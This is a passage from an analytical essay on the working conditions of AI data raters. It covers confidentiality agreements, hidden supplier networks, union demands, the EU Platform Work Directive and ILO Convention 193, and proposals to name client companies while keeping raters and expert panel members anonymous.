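A better confidentiality agreement would forbid raters from revealing users' data, gold labels still in use or dangerous examples. It would let them discuss the rating instructions, their pay and the kinds of material they judge. A rater who wasn't sure whether something was secret could ask a union or a regulator before going to the press.

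### Workers who don't know their client

Confidentiality also hides whom the raters work for. According to Rest of World's *Kenya* (2025), contracts with technology companies often limit what suppliers can say. Silva tried to reconstruct the supplier network from news reports, union statements and company publications, and found at least 30 suppliers of data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each.

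The list is probably incomplete, and it doesn't show which supplier's raters worked on which model. Little is known about working conditions at the 30 companies. Fairwork had scored only four of them, all below 5 out of 10. Of those four, two guaranteed the minimum wage and one protected freedom of association. Scale AI called parts of Fairwork's scoring subjective, while Appen said it had since raised its pay to at least the local minimum wage.

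Clients have the power to demand better conditions, because a single client can provide as much as 48% of a supplier's revenue. They already use this power to protect themselves. Amazon, for example, checks the cybersecurity of the suppliers it recommends to cloud customers and whether their staff sign confidentiality agreements, but Silva found no sign that it checks working conditions.

Some workers would refuse a job if they knew who had ordered it. Dias cites a Bureau of Investigative Journalism investigation that found gig workers in Africa had unknowingly helped the US military. Appen was one supplier to a secret unit called Big Safari. Raters who don't know their client can't object on grounds of conscience or tell the client when a supplier gives them a bad instruction.

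### What workers ask for

AWU-CWA and TechEquity call for pay for all time worked, clear standards, proper training, independent appeals against suspensions, and access to mental health care. They want workers to be able to raise concerns publicly despite confidentiality agreements. They also want the client to share legal responsibility with its suppliers and take part in union negotiations.

Silva wants technology companies to disclose which suppliers they use and on what conditions. The news agency AFP (2025) reported in October that Kenya's Data Labelers Association was preparing a code of conduct for the large platforms.

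None of these demands would require a company to publish its raters' names. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who labels data for five platforms, told AFP, "We're like ghosts. No one knows that we exist." A company could acknowledge her work and improve her conditions without putting her on a public list. AWU-CWA and TechEquity kept most of the people they quoted anonymous but named those who agreed. It would be sensible for companies, too, to let each rater decide whether to be identified.

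Naming the client does much more for accountability than naming the rater, because the client can change an instruction or pay for better conditions. Tech Policy Press' *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy* compares AI with the clothing industry, where unions have negotiated agreements with suppliers on reinstating workers and preventing sexual violence. It argues that secrecy and weaker unions make such agreements harder to win in AI. But naming the client isn't enough if the law doesn't hold the client responsible, as Kenya's amendments show.

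### The Platform Work Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, would meet some of these demands. It covers companies that organise paid work at a client's request, operate at least partly online, and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. It doesn't mention AI raters, but platforms such as Outlier seem to be covered. A developer that recruited raters only for its own models might not be, since it would have no outside client.

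| Subject | What raters would get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | A presumption that they are employees if the platform directs and controls their work | The platform can prove otherwise |
| Suspension and refused pay | Written reasons if an automated system was involved, and a reply within two weeks if they ask for a review. A human must make any decision to suspend them. | The platform reviews its own decision |
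| Monitoring | No automated processing of their private conversations or emotional state | Other monitoring can continue |
| Contact with colleagues | Private channels that the platform can't read | Confidentiality agreements may still apply |
| Safety | An assessment of the psychological risks of automated management | Only for employees, and it doesn't single out disturbing material |
| Retaliation | Protection from dismissal for using their rights under the directive | No general right to publicise bad instructions |
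| Suppliers | Their representatives can learn which intermediaries the platform uses | Clients and the public are not included |

If software had prompted the suspension of the Outlier worker who waited three months, the platform would have had to give written reasons by the day the suspension began. It would also have had to answer a request for review within two weeks, even if the worker was self-employed.

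The directive also bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to infer workers' political opinions or disabilities, so a platform that wanted to balance its rater pool by politics would probably have to ask raters directly. That seems right, because raters would at least know what the platform had recorded about them.

The directive's biggest limit is that it applies only to work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based. A rater in Nairobi gets no rights from it, even if Europeans use the model she helps to train.

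Most EU countries were also late in writing the directive into national law. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026, although several others already had some of the rules in place. According to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November.

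In June 2026, the International Labour Organization adopted Convention 193, a global treaty that could eventually help raters elsewhere, though it will bind only the countries that ratify it. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026) explains that the convention covers platform workers whether or not they are employees. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026) includes data work among the jobs it addresses.

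### Naming companies and shielding raters

The evidence supports a compromise in which developers publish the names of their suppliers, the rating instructions, the pay and the rules for suspending raters, but keep raters' identities private. The public could then question those who make the decisions, and raters would have less to fear from strangers.

This works less well for small projects. If a supplier has only 15 people rating answers in Swahili, naming the supplier and describing the task could let neighbours or local officials identify them. The developer could list its suppliers and publish its instructions separately, without saying which supplier handled which sensitive task. A regulator would still need to see that link, and each rater should know who her own client is.

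The compromise also does little to stop an employer from identifying a whistleblower, because managers can check who had access to a document or ask colleagues. Raters need both anonymity and legal protection from dismissal, and the protection should cover reports about harmful instructions. It should also bind the client, since a client can end a contract without dismissing anyone itself.

Named panels are the hardest case, because their members can't be anonymous. A secret ballot helps only when the members disagree. If twelve named pharmacists decide unanimously that a chatbot may give the dose of an abortion drug, everyone knows how each of them voted. The panel could publish its decision and reasons without the vote count, but then the public couldn't tell whether a member with a conflict of interest had changed the outcome. An independent body could check the individual votes for such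 conflicts and publish its findings.

The developer should also pay for members' security and legal help, and tell them about the risks before they accept. Even so, some pharmacists will refuse to serve under their own names, especially if they live where abortion is illegal. For questions like this one, it would be better for an independent body to check the experts' qualifications and interests and let them serve anonymously.
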